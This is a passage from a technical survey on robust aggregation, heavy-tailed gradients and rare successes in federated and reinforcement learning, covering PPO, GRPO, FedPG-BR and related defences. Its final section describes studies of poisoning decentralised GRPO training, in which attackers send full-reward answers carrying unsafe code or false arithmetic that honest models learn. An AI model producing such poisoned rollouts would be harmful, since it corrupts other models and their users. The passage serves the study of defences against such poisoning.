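Two studies from 2026 examine rare classes in federated learning, in which organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues trained a network attack detector with the coordinate-wise median and added noise for privacy. At the strongest privacy setting, the detector caught 20% of worms and 52.5% of shellcode attacks, both of which are rare attack types.

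This is weak evidence against the median, because the worm class had only five samples and detection of both types recovered with less privacy noise. With no privacy noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected class was still 75% of the rate for the best. Every client in this study had the same mix of data and averaged over batches, and a median does the least harm under those conditions.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) found that robust aggregation helped the rare class when there were real attackers. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases detected. Under attack, plain averaging scored 0.030 and robust aggregation scored 0.393. Without an attack, plain averaging scored 0.722. The comparison doesn't include robust aggregation without attackers, so it doesn't separate the harm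 done by the attack from any done by the filter.

*LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across poorly connected devices, calls it a critical weakness that robust rules are sensitive to legitimate differences in data. It avoids the problem by assuming every participant is honest.

### Why no rule can always be right

Better rules can reduce these losses, but only up to a limit. Theorem III of the 2021 paper states that every aggregation rule has inputs on which its expected squared error is at least δρ², regardless of the number of workers. If more than half of the workers may be corrupt, the error can be arbitrarily large.

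The argument is simplest with binary rewards. Imagine two worlds:

- In the first world, everyone is honest and each rollout succeeds with probability p.
- In the second world, honest rollouts never succeed. An attacker forges each submission with probability p and reports a reward of 1.

In both worlds the server receives a series of independent rewards, each equal to 1 with probability p, so a rule that uses only the rewards behaves identically in both. The correct estimate of the honest success rate is p in the first world and 0 in the second. For any estimate r, the errors |r − p| and |r| add up to at least p, so the expected error is at least p/2 in one of the worlds. More submissions don't lower this bound, because the two series remain indistinguishable.

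In the second world the number of forgeries varies by chance, so the attacker needs a limit somewhat above the average. With 1,000 submissions and p = 0.01, ten are forged on average, and the number would exceed a limit of 20 in fewer than one in 500 runs.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove their theorem the same way, using a rare value, ρ/√δ, that occurs with probability δ/2. The means of their two worlds differ by ρ√δ/2, whose square is δρ²/4. The proof therefore supports a smaller constant than the theorem states, but the error is still proportional to δρ².

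When successes are rare, a median of single-rollout rewards always ignores them, as if they were forged, so the policy never learns from those that are real. A mean always counts them as real, so the policy trains on any that are forged. The rewards alone cannot show which method is better.

If the success rate is higher than the attacker share, the tie can be broken, but only with more data. Among n submissions, attackers can forge at most δn successes, so a larger number proves that some are real. To see more than δn with about 98% probability, the server needs roughly

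n = 4p/(p − δ)²

submissions. At p = 0.01 with no possible attackers, the first success is proof, and it arrives after 100 rollouts on average. If attackers may control 0.5% of submissions, the server needs about 1,600, and at 0.9% it needs about 40,000. At 1% no number is enough. This is the basic trade-off between robustness and sample efficiency. Even after 1,600 submissions the server knows only that some of the successes are real, and up to about half could be forged.

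A server can tell the two worlds apart sooner if it has more information, such as the content of a submission or who sent it. Theorem II of the 2021 paper shows that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient keeps an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ, however long training runs. Here σ² is the variance of the gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

The proposed remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its past gradients. With a momentum of 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. If each worker produces one rollout per round and each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.01, about 63% of honest workers will have had a success in those 100 rounds. Forged successes would keep coming from the same few workers, unless attackers can change identities.

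The bucketing paper proves a similar limit for workers with different data. A server cannot distinguish an attacker from an unusual worker with valuable rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception for models large enough to fit every worker's data, because the honest gradients then shrink to zero together. The exception requires the variance between workers' gradients to be at most B² times the squared length of their mean, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the attacker share and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. Suppose each worker trains on its own problem, and only 1% of the problems currently produce a nonzero gradient, which is the same for each of them. Then B² is 99, and the attacker share must be below about 1 in 6,000 even if c is 1.

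### From supervised to reinforcement learning

The two-worlds argument also works when the learner chooses its own actions. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) constructed two tasks with two actions each. One action is rewarded half of the time, and the other is rewarded with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first task and (1 + ε)/2 in the second. An attacker who can corrupt a share ε of the episodes can make the tasks look the same, so no algorithm can reliably choose the better action, even with infinite data. If attackers can corrupt 1% of episodes, an improvement in the success rate from 0 to 1% is within this margin.

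However, the case for filtering is weaker when rewards are bounded. Zhang and colleagues proved that an unfiltered method, natural policy gradient, comes within order √ε of the best possible result if forged rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their filtered version withstands forged rewards of any size but guarantees only a larger gap, of order ε^(1/4). In a simulated humanoid with 1% of episodes corrupted, unfiltered training did about as well as without an attack when the attacker reversed rewards and multiplied them by up to 4. Unfiltered training failed when the multiplier was 64, but the filtered version kept working. A check that can only return 0 or 1 rules out such large rewards, although a worker that sends gradients can still send enormous gradients.

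Both guarantees assume that training starts from situations that cover what a good policy would encounter, but reaching those situations is usually the main difficulty when rewards are sparse.

Filtering is also more dangerous in reinforcement learning because a policy produces its own data. If a filter prevents the policy from learning from successes, they stay rare, and if the filter rewards the majority instead, they can become rarer. In the digits experiment, the frequency of the rare classes did not depend on what the network learned.

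Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions without known answers. The model samples several answers to each question and is rewarded for those that match the most common one. This majority vote plays the same role as a median, and there are no attackers. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) points out that the vote discards a correct answer whenever that answer is in the minority. On average this does little harm. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting improved accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for Mehrish's alternative, which also uses the similarity of the reasoning and the model's confidence.

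The harm is concentrated on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. When the majority is wrong, correct rollouts get no reward, the wrong answer becomes more likely, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this failure.

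*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through such a collapse on competition mathematics. The majority answer was almost always wrong from the start. The share of rollouts that agreed with it rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test with another model, taking up to 64 samples per question instead of 16 made the votes more stable. But when a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

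## Heavy-tailed gradients in simulated robot control, where trimming helped

Limiting outliers has improved learning in simulated robot control. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) measured how extreme the gradients became during training and tested the effect of reducing the extremes. Their experiments involved no attackers, and the extreme values came mostly from actions that turned out worse than expected.

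### The tasks and the measure

The experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy moves a robot by controlling its joints. In HalfCheetah, for example, a two-legged robot earns reward at every time step for running forward. Such rewards are dense, because even a poor policy gets a score that varies with how well it moves.

Garg and colleagues trained the policies with PPO. The baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from each situation, so each action has its own advantage. PPO collects 2,048 time steps of experience and reuses them for 320 gradient steps, each on a batch of 64 time steps. After the first gradient step, the policy differs from the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

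ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and each action contributes ρ · A · ∇ log π_new(a | s) to the gradient, where A is its advantage.

Standard PPO limits extreme values in three ways. It ignores a good action once its probability ratio exceeds 1.2 and a bad one once its ratio falls below 0.8. It also limits how far the critic's predictions can move, and it shortens any gradient whose length exceeds 0.5. Garg and colleagues removed all three limits in a variant called PPO-NoClip to study the gradients without them. Its smaller learning rate was enough to keep successive policies close together.

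They measured how heavy the tails were with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes a few distant values dominate the result. They reported the fourth root of the kurtosis, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution. Each estimate used the lengths of 64 gradients, one per time step, and they averaged the estimates over 30 random seeds and all eight tasks.

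The kurtosis of 64 values can't exceed about 62, or 2.81 after taking the fourth root, even if they come from a distribution with infinite kurtosis. The maximum occurs when 63 values are equal and one differs, as with one success among 63 failures or one failure among 63 successes. A high value therefore shows that outliers exist, but not whether they are worth learning from.

### Where the extreme gradients come from

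On fresh data, every ratio is 1, so a heavy tail must come from the advantages or the networks' gradients. The tails grew heavier as training went on. When Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, the heavy tail disappeared, so the advantages were the cause.

Garg and colleagues then separated the advantages by sign. The negative advantages developed heavy tails during training, while the positive ones stayed light-tailed. In HalfCheetah, the distribution of positive advantages hardly changed during training. They concluded that the critic's predictions were too high for the actions with negative advantages. If so, some of the extreme negative advantages were partly prediction errors and overstated how bad the actions were.

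On reused data, the ratios made the tails heavier still, especially early in training. A simple example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that the old and new policies both choose a joint force from a normal distribution with the same mean, but with standard deviations σ_old and σ_new. If σ_new is larger, the chance of a ratio above x falls roughly as x^(−α), where

α = σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²)

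Only moments of order below α are finite. If the new standard deviation is 10% larger than the old one, α is about 5.8. At 20% larger, α is about 3.3, so the kurtosis is infinite, and at about 41% the variance is infinite too. If the new standard deviation is smaller, the ratio has an upper limit, so it has no heavy tail.

To test whether these tails do harm, Garg and colleagues trained PPO-NoClip with 20 or 30 passes over each batch of experience instead of 10. The ratios became more heavy-tailed, but the advantages did not. Rewards fell on every task, and training became unstable at 30 passes. Extra passes also change the policy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tails. But the average difference between successive policies stayed small, which makes general policy drift a less likely explanation for the lower rewards.

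PPO's usual limits removed much of the heavy tail that reusing data had added to the gradients. They had no effect on the tail in the advantages, which was already present at the first gradient step, before any policy ratio could change.

### Capping the negative advantages

Garg and colleagues therefore added a cap on negative advantages to standard PPO. The cap improved average reward on five of the eight tasks and made no difference on the other three. They tuned it separately for each task, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. They acknowledged that such tuning may be impractical and presented the cap as a test of whether the tails do harm.

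A capped negative advantage is still negative, so the policy still learns to avoid the action, but less strongly. The cap may also help good actions, because PPO subtracts the mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains 63 advantages of +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, and one of −20. The outlier raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 2.7, so rescaling shrinks an advantage of +1 to about 0.5. If the outlier is capped at −3 before rescaling, the +1 becomes about 0.97 instead.

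### A geometric median of block means

The second remedy changes how PPO-NoClip combines gradients. It uses the median of means with a geometric median, and Garg and colleagues call their version Block-GMOM. For each batch of 64 time steps, it works as follows:

1. Split the batch into eight blocks of eight time steps.
2. Compute the average gradient of each block. This takes eight gradient computations, whereas a median over single time steps would take 64.
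3. Choose any starting point μ and give each block gradient gⱼ the weight 1/‖μ − gⱼ‖.
4. Move μ to the weighted average of the block gradients. Recompute the weights and repeat, for 100 rounds in total.
5. Pass the final μ to Adam, a standard optimizer, which updates the network.

The procedure runs separately for the policy and the critic. The weights in step 3 cancel the effect of distance, so every block has equal influence on μ.

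On seven of the eight tasks, Block-GMOM clearly improved on PPO-NoClip and came close to standard PPO. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot. Both versions without clipping used the same learning rate, so step size doesn't explain the gain. Block-GMOM did not outperform standard PPO, so the results show that a robust average can replace three separate limits with little loss in performance, but not that it works better than they do.

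The theory behind the method only partly explains this success. Garg and colleagues cite a theorem that relates the number of blocks to the probability that the error bound fails. Eight blocks correspond to a failure probability between 10% and 14% per estimate, and training takes many thousands of steps.

### Why the same trimming would hurt under sparse rewards

In these tasks, actions that beat the critic's prediction are common, and their advantages are light-tailed. A filter that shrinks extreme negative advantages leaves these positive ones intact. If it reduces the effect of one bad fall on training, the robot will probably encounter similar data soon, because every time step provides some reward information. Under sparse rewards, the outliers are the successes, which provide nearly all of the learning signal.

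Averaging within blocks also protects useful information only if most blocks contain some. A block of eight time steps of robot control nearly always does. If each block instead held eight whole rollouts with binary rewards, more than half of the blocks would typically contain a success only at success rates above about 8%. At a success rate of 1%, each block would need 69 rollouts, as calculated earlier, so eight blocks would need 552.

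### Outliers and exploration

Garg and colleagues also discuss an opposing view, that extreme gradients can help a policy explore. They cite *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which they summarise as finding better exploration when the gradient's higher moments are larger and its variance is fixed. Kurtosis is based on one of these, the fourth moment.

Chung and colleagues varied the baseline. The gradient's variance is lowest at some baseline b\* and rises equally on both sides, so b\* − ε and b\* + ε give the same variance. They compared such pairs on a problem with three actions, which had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best action about 0.6% of the time. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which in effect divides each action's update by its probability, so rare actions cause very large updates.

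Some runs settled permanently on the action with a reward of 0.7 when the baseline was 0.5 below b\*, but all of them found the best action when it was 0.5 above. A low baseline gives most actions a positive advantage, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it happened to try first. A high baseline makes most of the actions the policy tries less likely, so it keeps trying others.

The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two lesser goals were closer. Policies trained with low baselines quickly became nearly deterministic, and those with the lowest baseline reached none of the goals. Policies trained with higher baselines collected more reward, though they kept too much randomness to become optimal. The effect was less consistent under the ordinary policy gradient, and in one test the extra randomness lowered rewards.

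An example with two actions shows why kurtosis can't explain these results. The right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong action gives 0. The policy chooses the right action with probability p = 0.01, so b\* is 0.99. The table shows how much each outcome changes the policy's parameter θ per unit of step size. It covers three baselines: 1.5 below b\*, 1.5 above b\*, and equal to the success rate. Positive changes make the right action more likely.

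| Baseline | After the right action (1% of the time) | After the wrong action (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | +151 | −0.52 | +1 |
| 0.01 (success rate) | +99 | +0.01 | +1 |
| 2.49 | −149 | +2.52 | +1 |

The updates in the first and last rows are mirror images around their average, so they have the same variance and kurtosis. But if a filter removed the rare large update, the policy would unlearn the right action with the low baseline, where only the updates of −0.52 would remain, and learn it with the high baseline, where only the updates of +2.52 would remain. With the success rate as the baseline, 1% of the signal would remain, as in the earlier calculation.

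Chung and colleagues proved that a policy with the low baseline can choose the wrong action forever even without a filter, because it may never sample the right one. For the high baseline, they proved only that θ eventually passes any given level, not that it stays there.

Garg and colleagues reply that deep reinforcement learning is already fragile, so heavy tails are more likely to cause instability than useful exploration. Their experiments support this for robot control. But dense rewards guide a robot from the first step, so these tasks are a weak test of exploration. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up whose authors include Chung and Thomas, supports a middle position. It proves that the natural policy gradient can reach the best policy even though the variance of its updates is unbounded. This requires that the updates not be too aggressive,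 which the critic's baseline ensures without making the variance finite.

### Newer measurements in robot control

The 2021 results are for small networks trained from scratch. In *Ordered Policy Optimization*, Cho and Xu (2026) returned to MuJoCo and Atari video games. They agree that the tail of the ratios determines whether an update is reliable, but they object to PPO's fixed limits. In a simple control problem that they could solve exactly, most ratios lay outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet the estimated update was reliable because very large ratios were rare enough.

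Their method sorts the ratios in each batch and assigns the most extreme ones target values from a chosen tail curve. It accepts a few large ratios if they don't exceed the curve. This simple change to PPO performed well against established methods on both sets of tasks.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each sample's weight, also describes a tail. It equals the batch size if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one sample dominates. On four MuJoCo tasks, *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) found that gradually reducing the weight of outdated samples gave an effective sample size of about 87.5% of the batch. A method that gives exponentially more weight to actions with high advantages had only 46% to 70%, so its updates depended on fewer samples.

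### Tails in language-model training

Language models are often trained with one gradient step per batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that PPO's ratio limit then never takes effect. But DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, and Tülu 3 used four passes for its smaller models but one for the largest, to keep training stable. With one step on fresh data, the ratios are close to 1, so the advantages are again the most likely source of a heavy tail.

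With GRPO and binary rewards, we can calculate directly how heavy that tail is. At success rate p, the kurtosis of the advantages, before taking the fourth root, is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. It is about 98 both at p = 0.01, where the outliers are successes, and at p = 0.99, where they are failures.

Measurements on language models are less one-sided than those from robot control. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) split a GRPO gradient by the sign of the advantage. The positive part was 122% as long as the full gradient and the negative part 92%. These add up to more than 100% because the two parts partly cancel. GRPO has no critic whose errors could accumulate on one side, which may explain why this result differs from Garg and colleagues'. The negative part was still closer to the full gradient in direction, at an average angle of 28° versus 40.5° for the positive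 part.

For PPO, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) found that actions with negative advantages dominated the updates because their gradients were much larger. Neither study measured kurtosis, so neither shows whether a few extreme values or many moderate ones were responsible.

A gradient can also be an outlier just because the answer is long. *VL Norm* (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and compared each answer's gradient with the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. A filter based on distance would therefore tend to remove long answers, including correct ones.

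The ratios become a serious problem when training reuses old rollouts. In the GRPO measurements, removing the ratio limit made the gradient about 200 times as long. The tail is even heavier if the ratio applies to a whole rollout, because that ratio is the product of all the token ratios. If a rollout has 1,000 tokens and each token's ratio is randomly 1% above or below 1, the effective sample size is about 90% of the batch. With 5% deviations, it falls to about 8%.

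Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, studied this in systems that generate rollouts while updating the model, so the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old. They capped the weight of each rollout at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the caps and filters they tried. The effective sample size still fell, and then reward and accuracy collapsed. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes the same problem and warns that controlling the weights too tightly can remove so much information that learning stalls.

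Huang and colleagues instead lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, keeping it proportional to the square root of that size. The effective sample size depends only on the ratios, so a rare success doesn't lower the learning rate just by being rare. They also use a baseline that gives more weight to rollouts with large ratios and large gradients. In a task where the model used tools over many turns, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105. They mention that DeepSeek-V3.2 discards rollouts that differ too much from the current policy only if their advantage is negative.

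Evidence from supervised training is harder to apply. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated tail indices of 1.18 to 1.27 for some layers of a small language model, where 2 would indicate normally distributed noise. But it used an estimator that Garg and colleagues had found unreliable. The estimator gave 1.1 on normally distributed data that varied in only a few directions. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on question answering and found that the sizes of the gradient errors closely matched samples from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution.

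Even if supervised learning has heavy-tailed gradients, reinforcement learning may not need the methods used to handle them. Earlier research linked heavy tails in language-model pretraining to the success of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent, without these adjustments, also works well when language models learn from automatically checked rewards.

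## A distance filter for policy gradients from many workers

Garg and colleagues used robust averaging only to handle noise. Fan and colleagues designed a filter for reinforcement learning in which some workers may also be faulty or hostile. Their method, Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience (FedPG-BR), rejects any worker whose gradient is too far from the others'. The permitted distance depends on a constant, σ, which is hard to choose when rewards are sparse.

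In each round, the server sends the current policy to K workers. Each honest worker collects B rollouts in its own copy of the task, averages their gradients and sends the result back as one vector. The server does not receive the rollouts, and it keeps no record of what each worker sent in earlier rounds.

### The filtering step

The filter relies on a strong assumption. For every policy and every rollout, the gradient computed from that one rollout must lie within a fixed distance σ of the true gradient. An average of such gradients then also lies within σ, so two honest workers are never more than 2σ apart. Averages over many rollouts are usually much closer than that. With probability at least 1 − q, all honest workers lie within

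T = 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2K/q)

of one another. The operator chooses q. The server then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the "vector medians", which are the vectors that lie within T of more than half of all K vectors.
2. Compute the mean of the vector medians, and take the vector median closest to that mean as the reference.
3. Keep every worker within T of the reference.
4. If fewer than (1 − δ)K workers remain, where δ is the attacker share, start again from all K vectors with the distance 2σ instead of T.
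5. Average the vectors that remain.

In Fan and colleagues' paper, rule R1 is the test with T, and rule R2 is the backup with 2σ. R1 is stricter than R2 only if B is larger than V. In their experiments, K was 10 and q was 0.6, so V was about 7. With 16 rollouts per worker, T is 1.32σ, and with 48 it is 0.76σ.

A q of 0.6 is very high, because it guarantees only a 40% chance that T covers all honest workers. The method's convergence theorem requires q to be at most 1/(5KB), which is 1/800 for ten workers with 16 rollouts each. Lowering q to 1/800 would raise T to 2.2σ and make R1 looser than its backup.

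R2 does not detect an attacker whose vector lies within 2σ of the reference. Fan and colleagues argue that the reference lies within σ of the true gradient, so an undetected attacker can be up to 3σ from the true gradient. Under R1 the limit is 3σ√(V/B). Their proof covers only a case in which all honest workers send the same vector. If the honest workers' errors point in different directions, the reference can come from an attacker, and the true limit is somewhat higher (3.2σ is possible with seven honest workers and three attackers). The calculations below use the published limit.

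### Choosing σ when successes are rare

Suppose the reward is binary, the success rate p is 0.01 and there is no baseline. The gradient from a failure is then zero. For simplicity, suppose also that every success has the same score vector, with length 1. The true gradient then has length 0.01, so the gradient from a failure is 0.01 away from it and the gradient from a success is 0.99 away.

The assumption therefore requires σ to be at least 0.99. Under R2, an attacker's vector could then be 2.97 away from the true gradient, almost 300 times the gradient's length. Three attackers among ten workers could shift the average by 0.89, or 89 times the length of the true gradient. The two-worlds limit applies to any filter, but with this σ the filter also accepts vectors about three times as long as any real success.

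This problem arises for any policy, not only with the simplified score vectors. The average score vector of successes is ∇p/p, so some success must have a score vector that differs from the true gradient ∇p by at least (1 − p)/p times the gradient's length. At p = 0.01, σ must be at least 99 times that length. Using the success rate as a baseline only reduces this to 98.

The operator could instead fit σ to typical rollouts, for example by setting it to 0.02, twice the distance of a failure. Suppose ten honest workers each collect one rollout and one rollout succeeds. T is about 0.11, but the success is at distance 1 from the nine failures, so R1 rejects it. Nine workers remain, more than the required seven, so the backup never runs. The backup would also reject the success, since 2σ is 0.04. The server averages nine zeros and the policy does not change.

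The server also collects rollouts, but they can't fix this because it uses them only to correct the workers' average for how far the policy has moved since the round began. If that average is zero, the policy doesn't move, the correction stays at zero, and any successes in the server's rollouts have no effect.

Fan and colleagues note that the server can estimate σ. But at p = 0.01, a sample of 16 rollouts contains no successes 85% of the time, and the resulting estimate of σ would be too small. They also mention that σ may have a known upper bound in continuous control tasks where small changes in situation or action have only small effects. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 on success does not meet this condition.

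### What larger batches cost

T shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so larger batches limit attackers even if σ is large enough to cover every success. The table gives the largest shift that three attackers among ten workers could cause under R1 with σ = 0.99, as a multiple of the true gradient's length.

| Rollouts per worker | Rollouts per round | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 236 |
| 16 | 160 | 59 |
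| 100 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7.5 |
| 56,000 | 560,000 | 1 |

Even in the last row, the attackers' shift is guaranteed only to be no larger than the true gradient, so it could still cancel the gradient completely. The required batch grows roughly as 1/p², so at p = 0.001 each worker would need about 5.7 million rollouts. These are worst-case limits, and real attackers may do much less damage.

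Larger batches also help if σ is too small. With σ = 0.02 and 16 rollouts per worker, a worker with one success sends a vector of length 1/16 (0.0625), which is still too far from zero for either rule. With 100 rollouts per worker, the reference usually comes from a worker with exactly one success. R1 then keeps the workers with zero, one or two successes and rejects those with three or more. The rejected workers have about 26% of all successes, and the average over the kept workers is about 0.008 instead of 0.01.

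That loss is tolerable, and three attackers at the edge of the accepted range could shift the average by only about a third of the true gradient. Once batches are large enough to contain successes, a σ far below the theoretical requirement can therefore work better than one that meets it. But the operator loses the guarantee, has to run 1,000 rollouts per round, and needs a rough idea of the success rate to choose σ.

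### The experiments

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR with ten workers, three of them Byzantine, on three simulated tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft) and HalfCheetah. The team set σ to 0.06 for CartPole, 0.07 for LunarLander and 0.9 for HalfCheetah. Honest workers collected 12 to 50 rollouts per round, depending on the task.

The Byzantine workers sent random vectors, acted at random or sent reversed gradients. Without a filter, ten workers generally did worse than a single honest worker, and in some cases the policy learned nothing. With FedPG-BR, performance was close to that of ten honest workers. It was slightly worse against attackers who knew the filter and tried to stay just inside its limits. Each result was an average over ten runs.

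None of these tasks has sparse rewards. HalfCheetah's rewards are dense, and CartPole gives a point for every step the pole stays up. LunarLander comes closest, with a large bonus or penalty at the end, but it also scores the craft's position and speed throughout the flight. Honest workers therefore always had rewards to learn from, and their averages were similar enough for a fixed distance to work. On a task with a 1% success rate, even a worker with 48 rollouts per round would see at least one success in only 38% of rounds.

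### Replacing the fixed bound

Later methods have mostly dropped the assumption that every rollout lies within σ. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) object that such bounds make FedPG-BR's guarantees hard to compare with those of ordinary policy gradient methods. They propose ByzPG, which uses a server, and DecByzPG, in which the workers filter one another's gradients and agree on the new policy among themselves. Both assume only that the average squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ².

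This makes σ much smaller when successes are rare. In the example above, σ falls from 0.99 to about 0.1, because a success is far from the true gradient but contributes to the average only 1% of the time. The part of the error from noise and attackers is proportional to σ²/B, so keeping it small relative to the squared gradient requires a batch size that grows as 1/p instead of 1/p².

The weaker assumption still doesn't ensure that the filter keeps rare successes. Jordan and colleagues accept any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most the product of a constant, the attacker share and the average squared distance between honest workers. With a constant of 1, an attacker share of 0.3 and seven honest workers, a rule that always returns zero would meet this condition at p = 0.01 for batches of up to about 45 rollouts.

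*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also avoids a preset σ. It requires the error to be at most λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors, where λ depends on the rule and the number of attackers. Suppose seven honest workers each run one rollout, and one succeeds and sends a vector of length 1 while the other six send zero vectors. The honest mean has length 1/7 and the largest distance is 1, so a rule that returned zero would satisfy the requirement for any λ above 1/7. With three attackers among ten workers, λ exceeds 1/7 for every rule the paper lists, including the trimmed mean, the median and Krum.

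Their method also uses a form of worker momentum, corrected for changes in the policy. This should help more, because a success remains in a worker's messages for many rounds, so the worker doesn't need to collect a large batch all at once.

### Thresholds that change during training

Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026), in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, kept FedPG-BR's two rules but recalculated σ in every round as the mean distance between pairs of workers plus a weighted standard deviation of those distances. They trained five competing drone operators, two of which sent corrupted gradients, with 120 to 130 rollouts per worker. The workers' gradients moved further apart during training. With a fixed σ, the filter sometimes identified the three honest workers and sometimes accepted all five, but with the recalculated σ it consistently identified the honest three.

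The filter can still reject a lone success when σ changes. Suppose ten honest workers collect 16 rollouts each and only one worker has a success, at distance d from the others. Nine of the 45 pairs are at distance d and the rest at zero, so the mean is 0.2d and the standard deviation is 0.4d. With a weight of 1, σ is 0.6d. With the same V as before, T is about 0.79d, so R1 rejects the successful worker. The result is the same for any d, because the threshold scales with it. The calculation also includes the attackers' distances, so a very distant attacker raises the threshold for everyone, as the 84 inflated the standard deviation in the five-number example.

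Fixed values of σ are still in use. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of manipulation in federated reinforcement learning, included FedPG-BR among its defences, with σ set to 0.07 for 30 workers, ten of them Byzantine.

### Other ways to combine workers

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026), the server first applies a coordinate-wise trimmed mean to the updates from local power grids, then gives more weight to grids that earn higher rewards and raise fewer false alarms. Weighting by reward would favour a worker with a rare success, but the trimming could already have removed its contribution. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses value iteration instead of policy gradients. Value iteration estimates how much future reward each situation offers, and the paper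 applies a robust mean to batches of data within it.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attack on the direction of the combined update greatly reduced FedPG-BR's performance on all three tasks tested. Their defence divides the workers into groups, usually five, and trains a separate policy in each. It then chooses each action by a vote among the policies, or by taking the geometric median of their actions if actions are continuous. With 30% of workers malicious, the defence restored performance to about the level of unfiltered training without attackers.

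Voting can also lose the solution to a hard task, even if no filter removed the rare successes during training. Each policy learns from only about a fifth of the rollouts, with no sharing between groups. If only one policy learns to solve the task, the other four can outvote it at every step.

Fang and colleagues did not test this case, because their tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and a similar balancing problem. Jordan and colleagues used CartPole and LunarLander, with three Byzantine workers among 13. Ganesh and colleagues used CartPole and five MuJoCo tasks, and the drone operators in the 2026 study received a reward at every time step, based on service delays. These tasks all give frequent feedback, so the experiments show how well the methods resist attackers but not whether they would keep a success that only one worker in a hundred has found.

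## Screening shared answers in decentralised training

Recipients can read and check the written answers that workers send, whereas a server that receives gradients can do little more than measure how far apart they are. Blagoev and colleagues at the company Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel studied how to screen written answers in GRPO. They tested two checks on the text after rejecting filtering by reward.

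### The setting and the threat

The machines exchange their answers as text, as in the opening example. Each machine also has the answer key and the reward rule, so it scores everything it receives and updates its own copy of the model. In one version, all machines answer the same problems and each contributes a few rollouts to every group. In the other, each machine picks its own problems and produces all the rollouts in their groups.

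An attacker can send answers that earn the full reward but also carry unwanted content, which the other models then learn along with the solution. This works because the reward depends only on the format and the final result, while GRPO gives every token of the answer the same advantage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as largely safe from poisoned preference data because it uses no external preference labels, but notes that GRPO can still be poisoned when it trains on rollouts from untrusted machines.

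Blagoev and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters, groups of 12 rollouts and an attacker share of 25%. They tried four kinds of unwanted content: irrelevant text, unsafe code, false arithmetic and needless length. Without screening, all four spread to the honest models within 100 training steps.

### Why they did not filter by reward

Earlier work on gradients, including Krum, suggests discarding outliers, which here would mean answers with unusually high rewards. Blagoev and colleagues object that a very different answer is not necessarily malicious. They write that early in training the model needs its few high-reward outliers to improve. They do not test this claim, and none of their experiments includes a reward filter.

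Their group size of 12 supports the argument. A lone success in such a group lies √11, or 3.32, standard deviations above the mean reward, so a three-sigma rule drops it. But if three of the 12 answers come from an attacker and are the only ones to succeed, each lies only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule keeps all three. Later in training, when most honest answers also succeed, the attacker's rewards don't stand out.

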